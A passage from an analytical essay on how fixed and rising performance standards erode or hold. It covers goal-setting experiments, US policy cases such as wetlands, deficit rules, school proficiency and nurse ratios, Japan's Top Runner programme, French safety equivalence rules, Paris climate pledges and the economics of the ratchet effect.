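By the same formula, partial commitment would also stop the decline in the small model, but at a lower level. Suppose the official standard stays at 100 but people aim halfway between it and their current performance. Performance then settles at 84, compared with 92 under full commitment. If they give the official standard a weight of only 10%, performance settles at 20. A fixed standard can therefore still limit the decline when people privately aim well below it, provided that their commitment stops falling at some point. In the experiment, commitment was still falling when the last round began.

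I would conclude only that the students mostly lacked a workable strategy and that a higher target couldn't give them one, not that high standards fail. The stretch group's private goals, even after eroding, were far above the moderate group's goal of $117 million. The conference paper also found that significantly more students reached that profit in the stretch group than in the moderate group. And the stretch goal was feasible, since a set of simple decision rules for fares, fleet and hiring beat it by 5%, and more sophisticated rules beat it by 265%.

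For public institutions, the most useful finding is that people can abandon a standard without anyone changing it. The airline's board never lowered its target, and the participants had no power to lower it. Similarly, a written rule that an official must review every decision an AI system prepares could stay in place while officials followed an easier rule of their own. An auditor who checked only the written rule would miss this.

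The experiments can't show whether a fixed standard does better than a moving one, because no group had an official goal that fell with performance. Gary and colleagues say that lowering a goal might protect commitment or lead to underperformance. Their participants also pursued a single number, couldn't see how others were doing and played for a short time with little at stake. A public agency has several goals, and its failures harm people who had no part in choosing those goals. This harm matters when judging the wider spread of results, because a country has only one tax authority, whereas an investor with shares in many airlines can accept several bankruptcies for one great success.

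Barlas and Yasarcan added discouragement to their simulation and found a case for deliberately lowering a goal. The simulated organisation starts at a performance of 100 and has 200 days to improve. Its members compare the remaining gap with the remaining time, and lose motivation if the goal looks out of reach. They reach a goal of 400. With a goal of 450, they improve for a while and then give up as time runs out, and with a goal of 600, they stagnate well below it before giving up.

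The researchers then let management adjust the goal to the recent trend. Management starts with a goal of 900, lowers it until performance begins to improve, and then raises it step by step. Performance reaches about 500 in the same 200 days, which is better than any fixed goal achieved in that version of the simulation. If management allows 500 days, performance reaches the ideal level of 1,000.

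The result depends on a curve for how quickly people become discouraged, which Barlas and Yasarcan assumed rather than estimated from data. But it is a serious objection to the advice never to lower a standard. Their rule lets the goal fall after a bad year, but only to a minimum that is always above current performance. This prevents the drift because people have to keep improving. The Systems Thinker also accepts that it can be sensible to change a goal that was misdirected from the start.

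The simulated organisation and the participants in the experiments also started far below their goals. Meadows was mostly concerned with levels that people had already reached and were letting slip. A standard at such a level is less likely to look impossible, since people are meeting it or recently were, so it should be less likely to discourage them. Timing therefore matters. A standard of 100 is an ordinary goal if an institution fixes it while performance is still 98, but it becomes a stretch goal if the institution waits to restore it until performance has drifted to 67, and many staff may then respond as the students did.

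## Have fixed standards held in public policy?

Unlike the participants in the airline experiment, legislatures and agencies can change their official goals. They can also leave a goal in place while changing how they define, measure or enforce it. Several American standards have existed long enough to show what tends to happen, and Meadows wrote about two of the subjects they cover in her 1991 column.

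### Wetlands

Meadows complained that President George H. W. Bush had dropped a firm goal of "no net loss" of wetlands and decided that the country could lose a third of those it had left. The goal dated from Bush's 1988 campaign and let people drain or fill a marsh as long as somebody restored or created an equal area elsewhere. It worked mainly through the Clean Water Act, which requires developers to get a federal permit before filling a protected wetland and usually to compensate for the damage.

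Bush's administration kept the words "no net loss" but proposed a narrower definition of a wetland, which was a subtler change than Meadows' summary suggests. Critics estimated that a third or more of the remaining wetlands would not have met the new definition. The administration never adopted it, and later presidents of both parties endorsed the goal of no net loss.

The United States has rarely met its standard of no net loss of wetlands. Lang, Ingebritsen and Griffin (2024), in *Status and Trends of Wetlands in the Conterminous United States*, report the latest official survey, for which analysts compared aerial and satellite images of 5,048 plots from 2009 and 2019. The 48 contiguous states had a net loss of 221,000 acres over that period, or about 0.2% of their wetlands. In nearly seventy years of surveys, they avoided a net loss only once, in the early 2000s. The yearly loss has grown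 since then and was over 50% higher in 2009–2019 than in 2004–2009.

Still, losing 0.2% in a decade is close to meeting the goal. The country now loses about 21,000 acres of wetland a year, compared with more than 400,000 in the 1950s and 1960s. Not all of the improvement is due to the goal, because Congress had already passed other protections, including a 1985 law that denied farm subsidies to people who drained wetlands.

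The bigger problem is that the survey's total counts ponds as wetlands, including golf-course ponds, flooded mines and lagoons for farm waste. Marshes, swamps and other vegetated wetlands shrank by 670,000 acres, an area larger than Rhode Island, while ponds grew by 455,000 acres. Lang and colleagues point out that replacing a vegetated wetland with a bare one still reduces benefits such as cleaner water and storm protection. Even in the successful early 2000s, losses would have exceeded gains without ponds, according to the government's survey for those years.

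In the survey's preface, Deb Haaland, then secretary of the interior, proposed replacing the goal with "no net loss" of *vegetated* wetlands. Her proposal would change the definition to make the standard harder to meet, whereas Bush's officials had tried to make it easier.

Meanwhile, the law has come to protect fewer wetlands. In 2001 the Supreme Court removed some isolated waters from the Clean Water Act. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), it limited protection to wetlands with a continuous surface connection to relatively permanent waters such as rivers and lakes. In November 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency and the Army Corps of Engineers proposed an even narrower definition. Under the act, a developer can fill a wetland outside the definition without a federal permit or compensation, though some states have their own rules. The survey uses a separate, biological definition, so it counts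 wetland losses whether or not the act protects the wetland. But its data end in 2019, before the *Sackett* ruling and the 2025 proposal.

### The federal deficit

Meadows' other example was the budget deficit, which she thought no longer shamed anyone. In dollars, the drift since then looks very large. The deficit rose from $1.78 trillion in fiscal 2025 to $1.99 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The 2026 figure is over seven times the actual 1991 deficit of $269 billion.

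But dollars make a poor fixed standard, because prices rise and the economy grows. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Federal Surplus or Deficit [-] as Percent of Gross Domestic Product* puts the 1991 deficit at 4.4% of the economy. The budget was in surplus from 1998 to 2001, so the drift that Meadows saw had reversed within a decade. The deficit then reached 9.8% in 2009, after a financial crisis, fell to 2.4%, and rose to 14.5% in 2020, during a pandemic. The 2025 figure was 5.8%, or 5.9% in the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025), compared with a fifty-year average of 3.8%. For 2026, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026) gives 6.2%. The committee campaigns for smaller deficits and wants a target of 3%.

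As a share of the economy, the deficit is about 40% larger than when Meadows wrote. That is worrying because the country had no emergency in 2025 comparable to those of 2009 and 2020.

Besides the informal standard of public shame, Congress had a written one. *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) describes its history. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set yearly deficit limits that fell to zero in 1991. If officials projected a deficit more than $10 billion over the limit, the president had to cut spending automatically, though Social Security and several other programmes were exempt. In 1987 Congress repaired the mechanism for the cuts, which the Supreme Court had struck down, and at the same time postponed the balanced-budget deadline from 1991 to 1993.

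| Fiscal year | Limit set in 1985 | Limit set in 1987 | Actual deficit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 | $108 billion | $144 billion | $155 billion |
| 1989 | $72 billion | $136 billion | $153 billion |
| 1990 | $36 billion | $100 billion | $221 billion |
| 1991 | 0 | $64 billion | $269 billion |
| 1993 | none | 0 | $255 billion |

Even the revised limits didn't last. In October 1990 the White House budget office projected a 1991 deficit of $147 billion, which would have required cutting every non-exempt programme by about a third. Congress and Bush instead agreed on a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years and replaced the old system with new rules. Phil Gramm, one of the act's authors, later said that he and his colleagues had never wanted the cuts to happen, only to force a compromise by threatening them, and by that measure the act partly worked.

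The limit had also been easy to game. Officials judged compliance by a projection made in August, so a government could meet the limit by selling assets or delaying payments without changing its policies.

The 1990 rules included pay-as-you-go, which required Congress to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefit increases. This was a more sensible standard to fix, because Congress controls the laws it passes but not recessions. The rule was in force when the deficits turned into surpluses, although a booming economy helped. When deficits returned, the rule would have required automatic cuts, but in December 2002 Congress avoided them by setting the recorded balance to zero.

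Congress brought pay-as-you-go back in 2010 and has mostly treated it the same way since. The budget office keeps two tallies, called scorecards, of what new laws add to the deficit, and must order cuts if either shows a debt for the coming year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards*, Congress had excluded or erased about $17 trillion from the ten-year scorecard by 2024.

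The most recent round shows two ways around the rule at once. In July 2025 Congress passed a large tax and spending law. Lynch (2026), writing for the Congressional Research Service, notes that official estimators projected it would either add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years or reduce them by $366 billion, depending on the baseline. The second estimate used a current policy baseline, which treats extending an expiring tax cut as continuing existing policy and therefore as costing nothing (Washington Examiner, *Congress used government funding bill to ‘erase’ $3.4 trillion in deficits*, 2025).

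The scorecards still recorded a large debt, which the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* puts at $529 billion in the first year, enough to require up to $200 billion of cuts. In November 2025 Congress set both scorecards to zero, without repealing or breaking the pay-as-you-go law. In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (2026) correctly reported that the balance was zero and that the law required no cuts.

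### Every pupil proficient by 2014

The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in January 2002, gave states until 2014 to bring every pupil up to "proficient" in reading and mathematics. Schools that received federal money for poor pupils and kept missing their yearly targets faced increasingly severe penalties, up to a change of staff or management. But as the National Center for Education Statistics' *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* explains, states wrote their own tests and set their own standards for proficiency. A state could therefore close the gap between its results and the target by improving its schools or, much more easily, by lowering its pass mark.

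Bandeira de Mello, Blankenship and McLaughlin (2009), in *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales*, checked how often state pass marks had moved. They used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils in every state. If 70% of a state's pupils pass the state test, its pass mark is roughly as demanding as the NAEP score that 70% of them reach. NAEP stayed the same between 2005 and 2007, so a change in this equivalent score suggests that the state's pass mark became easier or harder.

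Across reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8, there were 58 cases in which a state had substantially changed its testing and had data for both years. In total, the pass mark became easier in 26 cases, became harder in 12, and showed no clear change in 20. In grade 8 reading, all seven clear changes made the pass mark easier.

The changes favoured easier tests, but not overwhelmingly. *NCES Finds States Lowered 'Proficiency' Bar* (Viadero, 2009), a report for *Education Week*, first stated that a majority of states had weakened their tests, but the newspaper later corrected this to nearly half of the changes. Many states hadn't substantially changed their tests, and most of those showed no clear movement. The study also couldn't show why a pass mark had moved. A state might have rewritten its test for good reasons and ended up with an easier one.

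The level of the pass marks is more damning than their movement. In grade 4 reading, 31 states set their "proficient" mark below NAEP's Basic score, which represents only partial mastery. NAEP's Proficient level is deliberately demanding, so a state could reasonably aim below that. Differences in how hard the pass marks were accounted for about 70% of the variation in pass rates between states, so comparing two states' pass rates would have revealed more about their tests than about their schools.

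Stricter pass marks might not have helped much. Bandeira de Mello and colleagues found at most a weak link between how strict a state's pass mark was and how well its pupils did on NAEP. This fits the earlier experiments, in which setting a higher target didn't show people how to reach it.

As 2014 approached, the yearly targets rose towards 100% and more schools missed them. Arne Duncan, the education secretary, warned in 2011 that 82% of schools could fail that year. The actual share was about half. Congress hadn't agreed on a new law, so the administration began offering waivers to states that adopted other reforms, and most states took one. No state met the 2014 deadline. In December 2015 Congress replaced the act with the Every Student Succeeds Act, under which states still test pupils every year but set their own long-term goals, with no national date for universal proficiency. In 2024,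 40% of fourth-graders scored below Basic in reading on NAEP.

Meadows mostly meant her remedy for levels people had already reached, so it would be unfair to count this as a simple failure of it. No large school system had ever made every pupil proficient by a serious test. The 2014 goal was a stretch goal with penalties attached, and many states responded by making it easier to reach.

### Nurses in hospitals and nursing homes

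California's limits on the number of patients per hospital nurse have lasted much better. The legislature passed the law in 1999, and the limits took effect in 2004. Since 2005 the limit has been five patients per nurse on general medical and surgical wards, and it is two in intensive care.

The ratios came under pressure early. In late 2004 Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger issued an emergency regulation to delay the step from six patients per nurse to five, citing a shortage of nurses. The nurses' union sued, a judge ruled against the governor in 2005, and he dropped his appeal later that year. During the COVID-19 wave in the winter of 2020–21, the state let hospitals apply for temporary waivers, but it stopped doing so within months. A 2019 law made enforcement stricter by introducing fines of $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for later ones.

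Hospitals could also have met the ratio with less skilled staff, because the rule lets them count some licensed vocational nurses, who have less training than registered nurses. Opponents expected hospitals to do this to save money, but a 2011 study by McHugh and colleagues in *Health Affairs* found that the skill level of hospital nursing staff had not fallen.

The standard held and hospitals hired more nurses, but it is less clear that patients did better. Linda Aiken and colleagues (2010) surveyed over 22,000 nurses in California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania and linked their answers to hospital records. On medical and surgical wards, California's nurses had about two fewer patients each than nurses in the other two states. The researchers estimated that with California's ratios, surgical deaths would have been 13.9% lower in New Jersey and 10.6% lower in Pennsylvania. But hospitals with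 more nurses may also be better in other ways, and a comparison at one point in time can't fully separate the effect of staffing from those other differences.

Cook, Gaynor and colleagues (2012) dealt with this problem better by following Californian hospitals over time and comparing those that had to hire to meet the ratios with those that already met them. Staffing improved where the law required it, but measured patient safety did not improve relative to the other hospitals. The study's measures of safety were narrow, so it may have missed some benefits of the ratios. The Californian evidence is much stronger on whether a fixed standard can protect staffing than on whether the extra staffing saved lives.

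The federal staffing minimum for nursing homes lasted a much shorter time. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, issued it in 2024. According to GIV Healthcare's *CMS repeals 2024 nursing home staffing mandate*, homes would have needed a registered nurse on site at all hours and 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides. A home with 100 residents would have needed about 43 eight-hour shifts a day, seven of them by registered nurses.

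KFF, a health-policy research organisation, estimated that fewer than one in five nursing homes met all the hourly minimums when the agency issued the rule. Republican-led states and industry groups sued, and Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025) reports that they called the rule an existential threat to homes. Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS scraps 24-hour RN rule for nursing facilities* notes that critics also argued there weren't enough nurses to hire. The rule was to take effect in three phases from 2026, so its opponents had two years to stop it before homes had spent much on complying.

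A federal court struck down the 2024 minimum staffing standards for long-term care facilities in April 2025, according to MacEachern (2025), in *RIP*, a trade newsletter article on the rule's end. The tax and spending law of July 2025 then barred the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services from enforcing the minimums until October 2034. In December the agency withdrew them in its *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025). Homes went back to the older requirement of a registered nurse for eight consecutive hours a day. Two less costly parts of the 2024 rule survived, according to Manatt's *Trump Administration Repeals Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities*. Homes still have to assess what staff their residents need, and states still have to report how much of their Medicaid payments goes to care workers.

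The minimums never took effect, so nobody can measure whether they would have helped residents. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had predicted they would prevent about 13,000 deaths a year. That estimate depends on homes being able to find the staff, which the industry disputed.

### How fixed standards give way

Some of these standards failed in more than one way, so they appear more than once below.

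| What gave way | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| The number or deadline | Congress moved the balanced budget from 1991 to 1993, then dropped the date. It also dropped the 2014 deadline for schools. |
| The definition | New ponds offset lost swamps, and courts and agencies narrowed the range of wetlands the law protects. |
| The measurement | Some states made their tests easier. Under one budget baseline, extending tax cuts cost nothing. |
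| The enforcement | Congress reset the pay-as-you-go scorecards. The education department gave most states waivers. |
| The whole rule | A court, Congress and the agency each blocked or withdrew the nursing-home minimums before they took effect. |
| Nothing lasting | California's nurse ratios survived a governor's challenge and a pandemic. |

A new deadline or a repeal is public, but changes to how a standard is defined or measured are harder to see because the wording stays the same. The "no net loss" goal for wetlands is worded as it was in 1989, but a golf-course pond can now offset the loss of a swamp in the national total. The same could happen to a rule requiring human review of automated decisions if a quick glance came to count as review.

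Independent measures revealed the erosion of standards in the wetland and school cases but didn't reverse it. The states had no control over NAEP, and the wetland surveyors kept their own definition whatever the courts decided. Congress had even less excuse in the budget case, since it had the unfavorable estimate when it cleared the scorecards.

Any explanation of why California's ratios held is partly guesswork, because the one surviving standard differs from the others in many respects. One likely reason is that a nurse can count patients during a shift, without a survey or an economic forecast. Violations also burden the nurses who notice them, and those nurses had a union that could take the governor to court. Wetlands have no similar group on site to defend their standard, and many nursing-home residents are too ill to fight for one. Hospitals can also meet the ratio directly by hiring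 nurses, whereas schools cannot buy universal proficiency and Congress cannot guarantee the size of next year's deficit.

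## Do standards tied to the best performance keep rising?

California's nurse ratios have not been loosened, but they have not become stricter either. Meadows preferred a standard that would rise with the best performance achieved. In the small model of the three rules, such a standard rose only when a good result came from outside the loop, so a real scheme needs a source of such results. Japan takes them from the best product on sale, while under the Paris Agreement each country's new pledge is supposed to exceed its last one.

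### The best product on the market

In the 1990s Japanese officials worried that new appliances were no longer more efficient than the ones they replaced, according to Nordqvist's *The Top Runner policy concept* (2007). They responded with the Top Runner programme. Officials find the most efficient product in a category and make its efficiency the standard that every manufacturer has to meet some years later. They then repeat the process with the new best product.

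According to Siderius and Nakagami's *A MEPS is a MEPS is a MEPS* (2012), manufacturers get between three and eleven years to meet a standard, 5.6 on average. The standard applies to the sales-weighted average efficiency of the products a firm sells in Japan, so the firm can keep selling an inefficient model if it sells enough efficient ones. The paper also reports that officials can ignore the best product if it depends on a unique patented technology, or if buyers would never recover its high price through lower running costs. Officials can also set the standard above the best product. According to the IEA's *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC*, the 2010 standard for small room air conditioners was 3 to 4% above the best products of 2005, because the committee that set it thought manufacturers could improve that much.

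In the first round, most products beat the expected improvement.

| Product | Period | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Small wall-mounted air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 63% | 67.8% |
| Copying machines | 1997–2006 | 30.8% | 72.5% |
| Vending machines | 2000–2005 | 33.9% | 37.3% |
| Oil-filled transformers | 1999–2006 | 30.3% | 13.1% |

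Transformers fell short because buyers switched to larger ones, which lose more energy. bigEE, an information service on energy efficiency, reports an expected improvement of 35% across 13 product groups and an actual improvement of 48%.

These figures may partly reflect easy targets, as Siderius and Nakagami acknowledge. By 2002 every desktop computer already met the standard for 2005. Nobody knows how much manufacturers would have improved their products without the programme. The European Union, which offers a rough comparison, aims for the efficiency that costs buyers least over a product's lifetime. Siderius and Nakagami estimated that its standards would save 16% of household electricity, against 11% for Top Runner, and considered the two results similar. So there is little sign that basing standards on the best product saves more electricity than basing them on buyers' costs.

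The programme has grown from 11 products to 31, according to the IEA's *Top Runner Programme*, and the second round required further improvements of 21% for refrigerators and 22.4% for small air conditioners. But after 2010, the next target year for wall-mounted home air conditioners was 2027. The standard stayed level in between, because a new record doesn't raise it until officials begin another round.

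### At least as safe as what already runs

GAMAB, short for "globally at least as good", is a French principle for railway safety. Since 2003, French law has applied a version of it to metros and trams called GAME, with "equivalent" in place of "good". A new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones that provide a comparable service.

The French test requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one, though people sometimes take it to mean as safe as the best. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the government agency that oversees these systems, explains how developers can pass it. Where no technical standard settles the matter, they can compare their design with a system already in service. That system must be of the same type, such as a metro for a metro, and must have run for at least two years without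 an accident or near-accident revealing a safety defect. Developers must also meet any technical standards that have changed since engineers designed the older system, or justify departing from them. The required level of safety therefore rises mainly when engineers revise those standards, while the older system sets the minimum.

The guide also doesn't let developers offset a higher risk of derailment by hitting fewer pedestrians, or count the accidents avoided when people take the tram instead of driving. Road travel is so much more dangerous that almost any tram would pass if developers could count this benefit, and the guide warns that this would lower the safety of future systems.

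France applies the same principle to automated road vehicles. Under STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), a developer who argues that a system is safe by comparing it with an existing one normally has to choose another automated system with two years of good experience. Being safer than a human driver is therefore not enough for this kind of argument. If no suitable system exists, the developer has to analyse the risks in detail.

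Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Yet several AI companies reserve the right to make a similar comparison. GAMAB rules this out by excluding reference systems with a poor record. It is hard to say how much safety GAMAB has added, because French systems must also follow detailed technical regulations, which take precedence over any comparison.

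### A law against weakening standards

American law pushes appliance efficiency standards up over time. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, which Congress later strengthened, lets the Department of Energy set minimum efficiencies for products such as refrigerators and furnaces. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025), the department must review each standard at least every six years. A new standard must achieve the largest improvement that is technologically feasible and economically justified. A no-backsliding rule stops the department from amending a standard to allow greater energy use or lower efficiency.

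The standards rose for decades. New refrigerators now use about three quarters less energy than those of the early 1970s, although better technology and state standards also contributed. In January 2001, the department published a stricter standard for central air conditioners, and the incoming Bush administration tried to weaken it before it took effect. In 2004, a federal appeals court applied the no-backsliding rule in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham*, holding that the department could not weaken a standard once it had published it.

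The second Trump administration has attacked standards in several ways despite the no-backsliding rule. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, postponed seven standards, and in May Trump signed four resolutions in which Congress repealed appliance rules, as Solano recounts in *A Year After DOE's Efficiency Rollback, Four Rules Are Gone for Good*. One resolution removed the new limits for tankless gas water heaters, which CEI, a free-market group, had campaigned against. The no-backsliding rule did not prevent the repeals because it binds the department, not Congress. The law that Congress used also forbids an agency from reissuing substantially the same rule without new legislation, so these repeals are harder to reverse than an ordinary change of policy.

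That same month the department announced 47 proposals to remove or reduce regulations, many of them efficiency standards. It argued that the no-backsliding rule protects only the levels Congress wrote into the statute, so the department could undo anything it had added since. The Congressional Research Service says this seems to conflict with the 2004 ruling. The department has a better case on water use, because another appeals court concluded in 2024 that the law doesn't let the department limit how much water dishwashers and washing machines use.

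By February 2026 the administration had proposed weakening or removing standards for 17 product categories, according to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *States Can Avert Utility Bill Hikes from Federal Efficiency Standards Rollbacks* (2026). The project campaigns for strong standards and wants states to adopt any that the federal government drops. Several states have passed laws to do this, but the laws work only if the department removes every federal standard for a product. If it removes only the newest standard and leaves an older, weaker one, federal law still stops states from setting their own.

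A government can also stop defending a standard in court. In November 2025 an appeals court voted two to one to uphold stricter rules for home furnaces and commercial water heaters (Farah, *DC Circuit backs DOE efficiency rules for furnaces, water heaters*, 2025). Gas companies had argued that the rules would force people to buy appliances that didn't fit their existing chimneys. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that in April 2026 the government told the Supreme Court it now agreed with the industry's reading of the law. In June the justices told the appeals court to reconsider "in light of the position" of the administration (Farah, *Supreme Court revives gas industry fight over Biden efficiency regs*, 2026). If the industry wins, the standards will disappear without the Energy Department having amended them.

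Congress may also change the no-backsliding rule. In February 2026 the House voted 217–190 for a bill that would let the government repeal existing standards and would make new ones harder to adopt (Portuondo, 2026, *House approves bill gutting DOE authority over appliance efficiency*). The bill then went to a Senate committee.

The most recent disputes are about procedure. In July the department proposed new rules for how it sets standards. *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (Department of Energy, 2026) presents them as a permanent end to costly mandates. In August, in *State of Mississippi v. Department of Energy* (Oldham, 2026), an appeals court sided with several states against the 2024 standards for stoves and ovens. The department had issued those standards through a shortcut meant for rules with broad support, without first asking for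 public comment. Neither that ruling nor the one in the furnace case was based on backsliding.

So the rule has slowed the department more than it has protected the standards. Congress repealed four rules within months, but the department's proposals for the 17 product categories were still not final nine months after the May announcement.

The standards also have defenders among manufacturers. Walton's *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes* (2026) reports that manufacturers welcomed a more predictable procedure but said it should not apply retroactively to finished standards. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project says they have warned that repeal would strand their investments and let in cheap, inefficient imports. Beveridge & Diamond's *Coalition of U.S. States and Cities Lays Groundwork for Legal Challenge* predicts that some businesses will take the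 other side where they have yet to bear most of the cost of complying. A standard is probably easiest to remove between its publication and its deadline, as the fate of the nursing-home minimums also suggests.

### Climate pledges that may only grow

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country submits a climate pledge every five years. Article 4 says that each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the country's current one and reflect its highest possible ambition. The International Court of Justice treated this as an obligation in a July 2025 advisory opinion. But the agreement has no penalties, and its compliance committee can only help and encourage countries to comply.

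Brazil's climate pledge shows how a target can weaken while appearing to stay the same. Brazil had promised to cut emissions to 43% below their 2005 level by 2030. In 2020 it repeated the percentage but used a revised estimate of 2005 emissions, 2.8 billion tonnes instead of 2.1 billion. That raised the amount it could emit in 2030 from about 1.2 billion tonnes to 1.6 billion. A later government restored the original level in 2023.

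Pledges have nevertheless become stronger overall. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects warming of 2.3–2.5°C this century if countries carry out their pledges in full, compared with 2.6–2.8°C in the previous year's report. Under current policies, it projects 2.8°C. This is lower than the 3–3.5°C expected when countries adopted the agreement, though cheaper solar and wind power would have brought about some of that reduction anyway. Global emissions rose by 2.3% in 2024, to a record 57.7 billion tonnes. Only 60 parties, fewer than a third, had submitted or announced new pledges for 2035 by the end of September 2025.

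The Paris rule differs from Meadows' remedy because it compares each pledge with the previous one, not with what the country has achieved. A government can therefore comply by pledging more each time, even if it misses every target. In December 2024 the United States raised its pledge from a 50–52% cut in emissions by 2030 to a 61–66% cut by 2035. The next administration took the country out of the agreement in January 2026.

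A government that intends to keep its promises has the opposite incentive, to start low. China aimed for 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2030 and reached that target in 2024. Many analysts thought it could easily meet its next pledge, to cut emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. The modest pledge might reflect caution about an uncertain economy, but it would also be expected from a country that knows each pledge sets the minimum for the next.

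### Why people hide what they can do

If good performance leads to a higher target, people who expect to face that target have a reason to perform less well. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In the classic case, Soviet factory managers avoided exceeding the plan by much because planners would build the extra output into the next year's plan. Joseph Berliner described this practice after studying interviews with former managers in the 1950s.

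A small example shows how strong the incentive can be. A manager earns 1 for each unit above target and loses 1 for each unit below it. Each unit produced beyond 100 takes effort or trouble equivalent to losing 0.3, and the manager can produce at most 120 units. The job lasts five periods. The target starts at 100 and then equals the best output so far.

If the manager produces 120 from the start, the first period brings a bonus of 20 at a cost of 6. The target then rises to 120, so the remaining four periods bring no bonus and cost 6 each, which leaves the manager with −10 overall. A manager who produces 100 until the last period and then 120 ends with 14.

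| First period with output of 120 | Total bonus | Total cost | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| 2 | 20 | 24 | −4 |
| 3 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 4 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 20 | 6 | 14 |

The bonus is the same in every row because the manager gets paid only once for each improvement but has to keep it up in every later period. With a target fixed at 100, the manager would produce 120 in every period and net 70. The firm would get 100 extra units over the five periods instead of 20, at the same bonus per unit.

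Martin Weitzman worked out a more general version in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). In his model, the target moves by a fraction λ of the difference between output and target, and the manager stays indefinitely and discounts future income at a rate r. A bonus of b per unit then motivates the manager only as much as a one-time bonus of

b × r / (r + λ)

Suppose b is 1 and r is 10% a year. If the target rises each year by half of any excess, the bonus is effectively worth 0.17. An extra unit costs 0.3 in the example, so the manager doesn't produce it. If the target rises by only a fifth of the excess, the bonus is worth 0.33 and the manager produces the extra unit. Raising a standard slowly can therefore bring more improvement than raising it at once.

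Later work, such as Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1988), traced the problem to a lack of commitment. An employer could promise not to raise the target, but the worker knows that the employer will have an incentive to break that promise after seeing what the worker can do.

The effect depends on the improvement having a continuing cost. Suppose the manager could reach 120 by paying 6 just once, for a better design. The net gain would then be 14 in any period, so the manager would have no reason to wait. Many appliance improvements are closer to this case, which may be one reason Top Runner's targets didn't stop manufacturers from exceeding them. Careful human work, such as reviewing case files, is closer to the original example.

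Researchers have found people holding back in several settings. The sociologist Donald Roy recorded his own and his colleagues' work in an American machine shop in the 1940s. In *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952), he reported that operators on well-paid jobs limited their output to earn about $1.25 an hour because they expected management to cut the piece rate if they earned more. Hugh Macartney studied schools in North Carolina, where pupils' earlier scores determined the targets for later grades. In *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability* (2016), he inferred from test results that schools held back more when they would keep the pupils for longer and so face the higher targets themselves.

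But the effect isn't universal. Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck (1999) found little sign of it in contracts between farmers and landowners. Some employers also seem to avoid causing it. Raffi Indjejikian and colleagues (2014) found that more profitable American firms rarely raised managers' profit targets after a good year, though they often lowered them after a bad one. Rarely raising targets protects the incentive to do well, but combined with lowering them after bad years, it looks a lot like Meadows' trap.

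### Setting targets by other people's results

Andrei Shleifer proposed a way to avoid the ratchet in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). To encourage local monopolies to cut costs, a regulator can base each firm's price on the average costs of similar firms elsewhere. A firm that becomes more efficient then keeps the savings, because its own costs don't affect its price. Shleifer's example was Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, which had begun paying hospitals a fixed amount for each type of case instead of reimbursing whatever they spent.

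Suppose the manager example has two managers, and each one's target is the other's output in the same period. An extra unit now brings a manager 1 and costs 0.3, and it doesn't change that manager's own target. Both managers therefore produce 120 from the start. Their outputs match, so neither earns a bonus, and the firm has to pay each a salary of at least 6 per period to make the job worthwhile.

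*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) offers experimental support for competition as a remedy, though of a somewhat different kind. In its laboratory labour market, firms could respond to high output by demanding more. Workers held back output substantially when each was tied to one firm, but almost stopped doing so when firms competed for workers or workers competed for jobs.

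Yardstick competition needs comparable participants. A hospital with sicker patients will look wasteful next to others unless the regulator adjusts for the difference, and hospitals can dispute every adjustment. Shleifer added that the regulator must ignore complaints and be willing to let inefficient firms go bankrupt. It is hard to imagine a regulator letting the only hospital in a region fail, and harder still to imagine this for a court or a tax office.

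Targets also fall when everyone gets worse together. If both managers slip to 90, both targets fall to 90 and neither manager faces a penalty. This turns the excuse in Meadows' account, that everybody else is having trouble too, into an official rule. One fix would be to hold each manager to the best result the other has *ever* achieved. Targets could then never fall, and managers still wouldn't raise their own targets by doing well, but one manager's lucky year would permanently raise the other's target.

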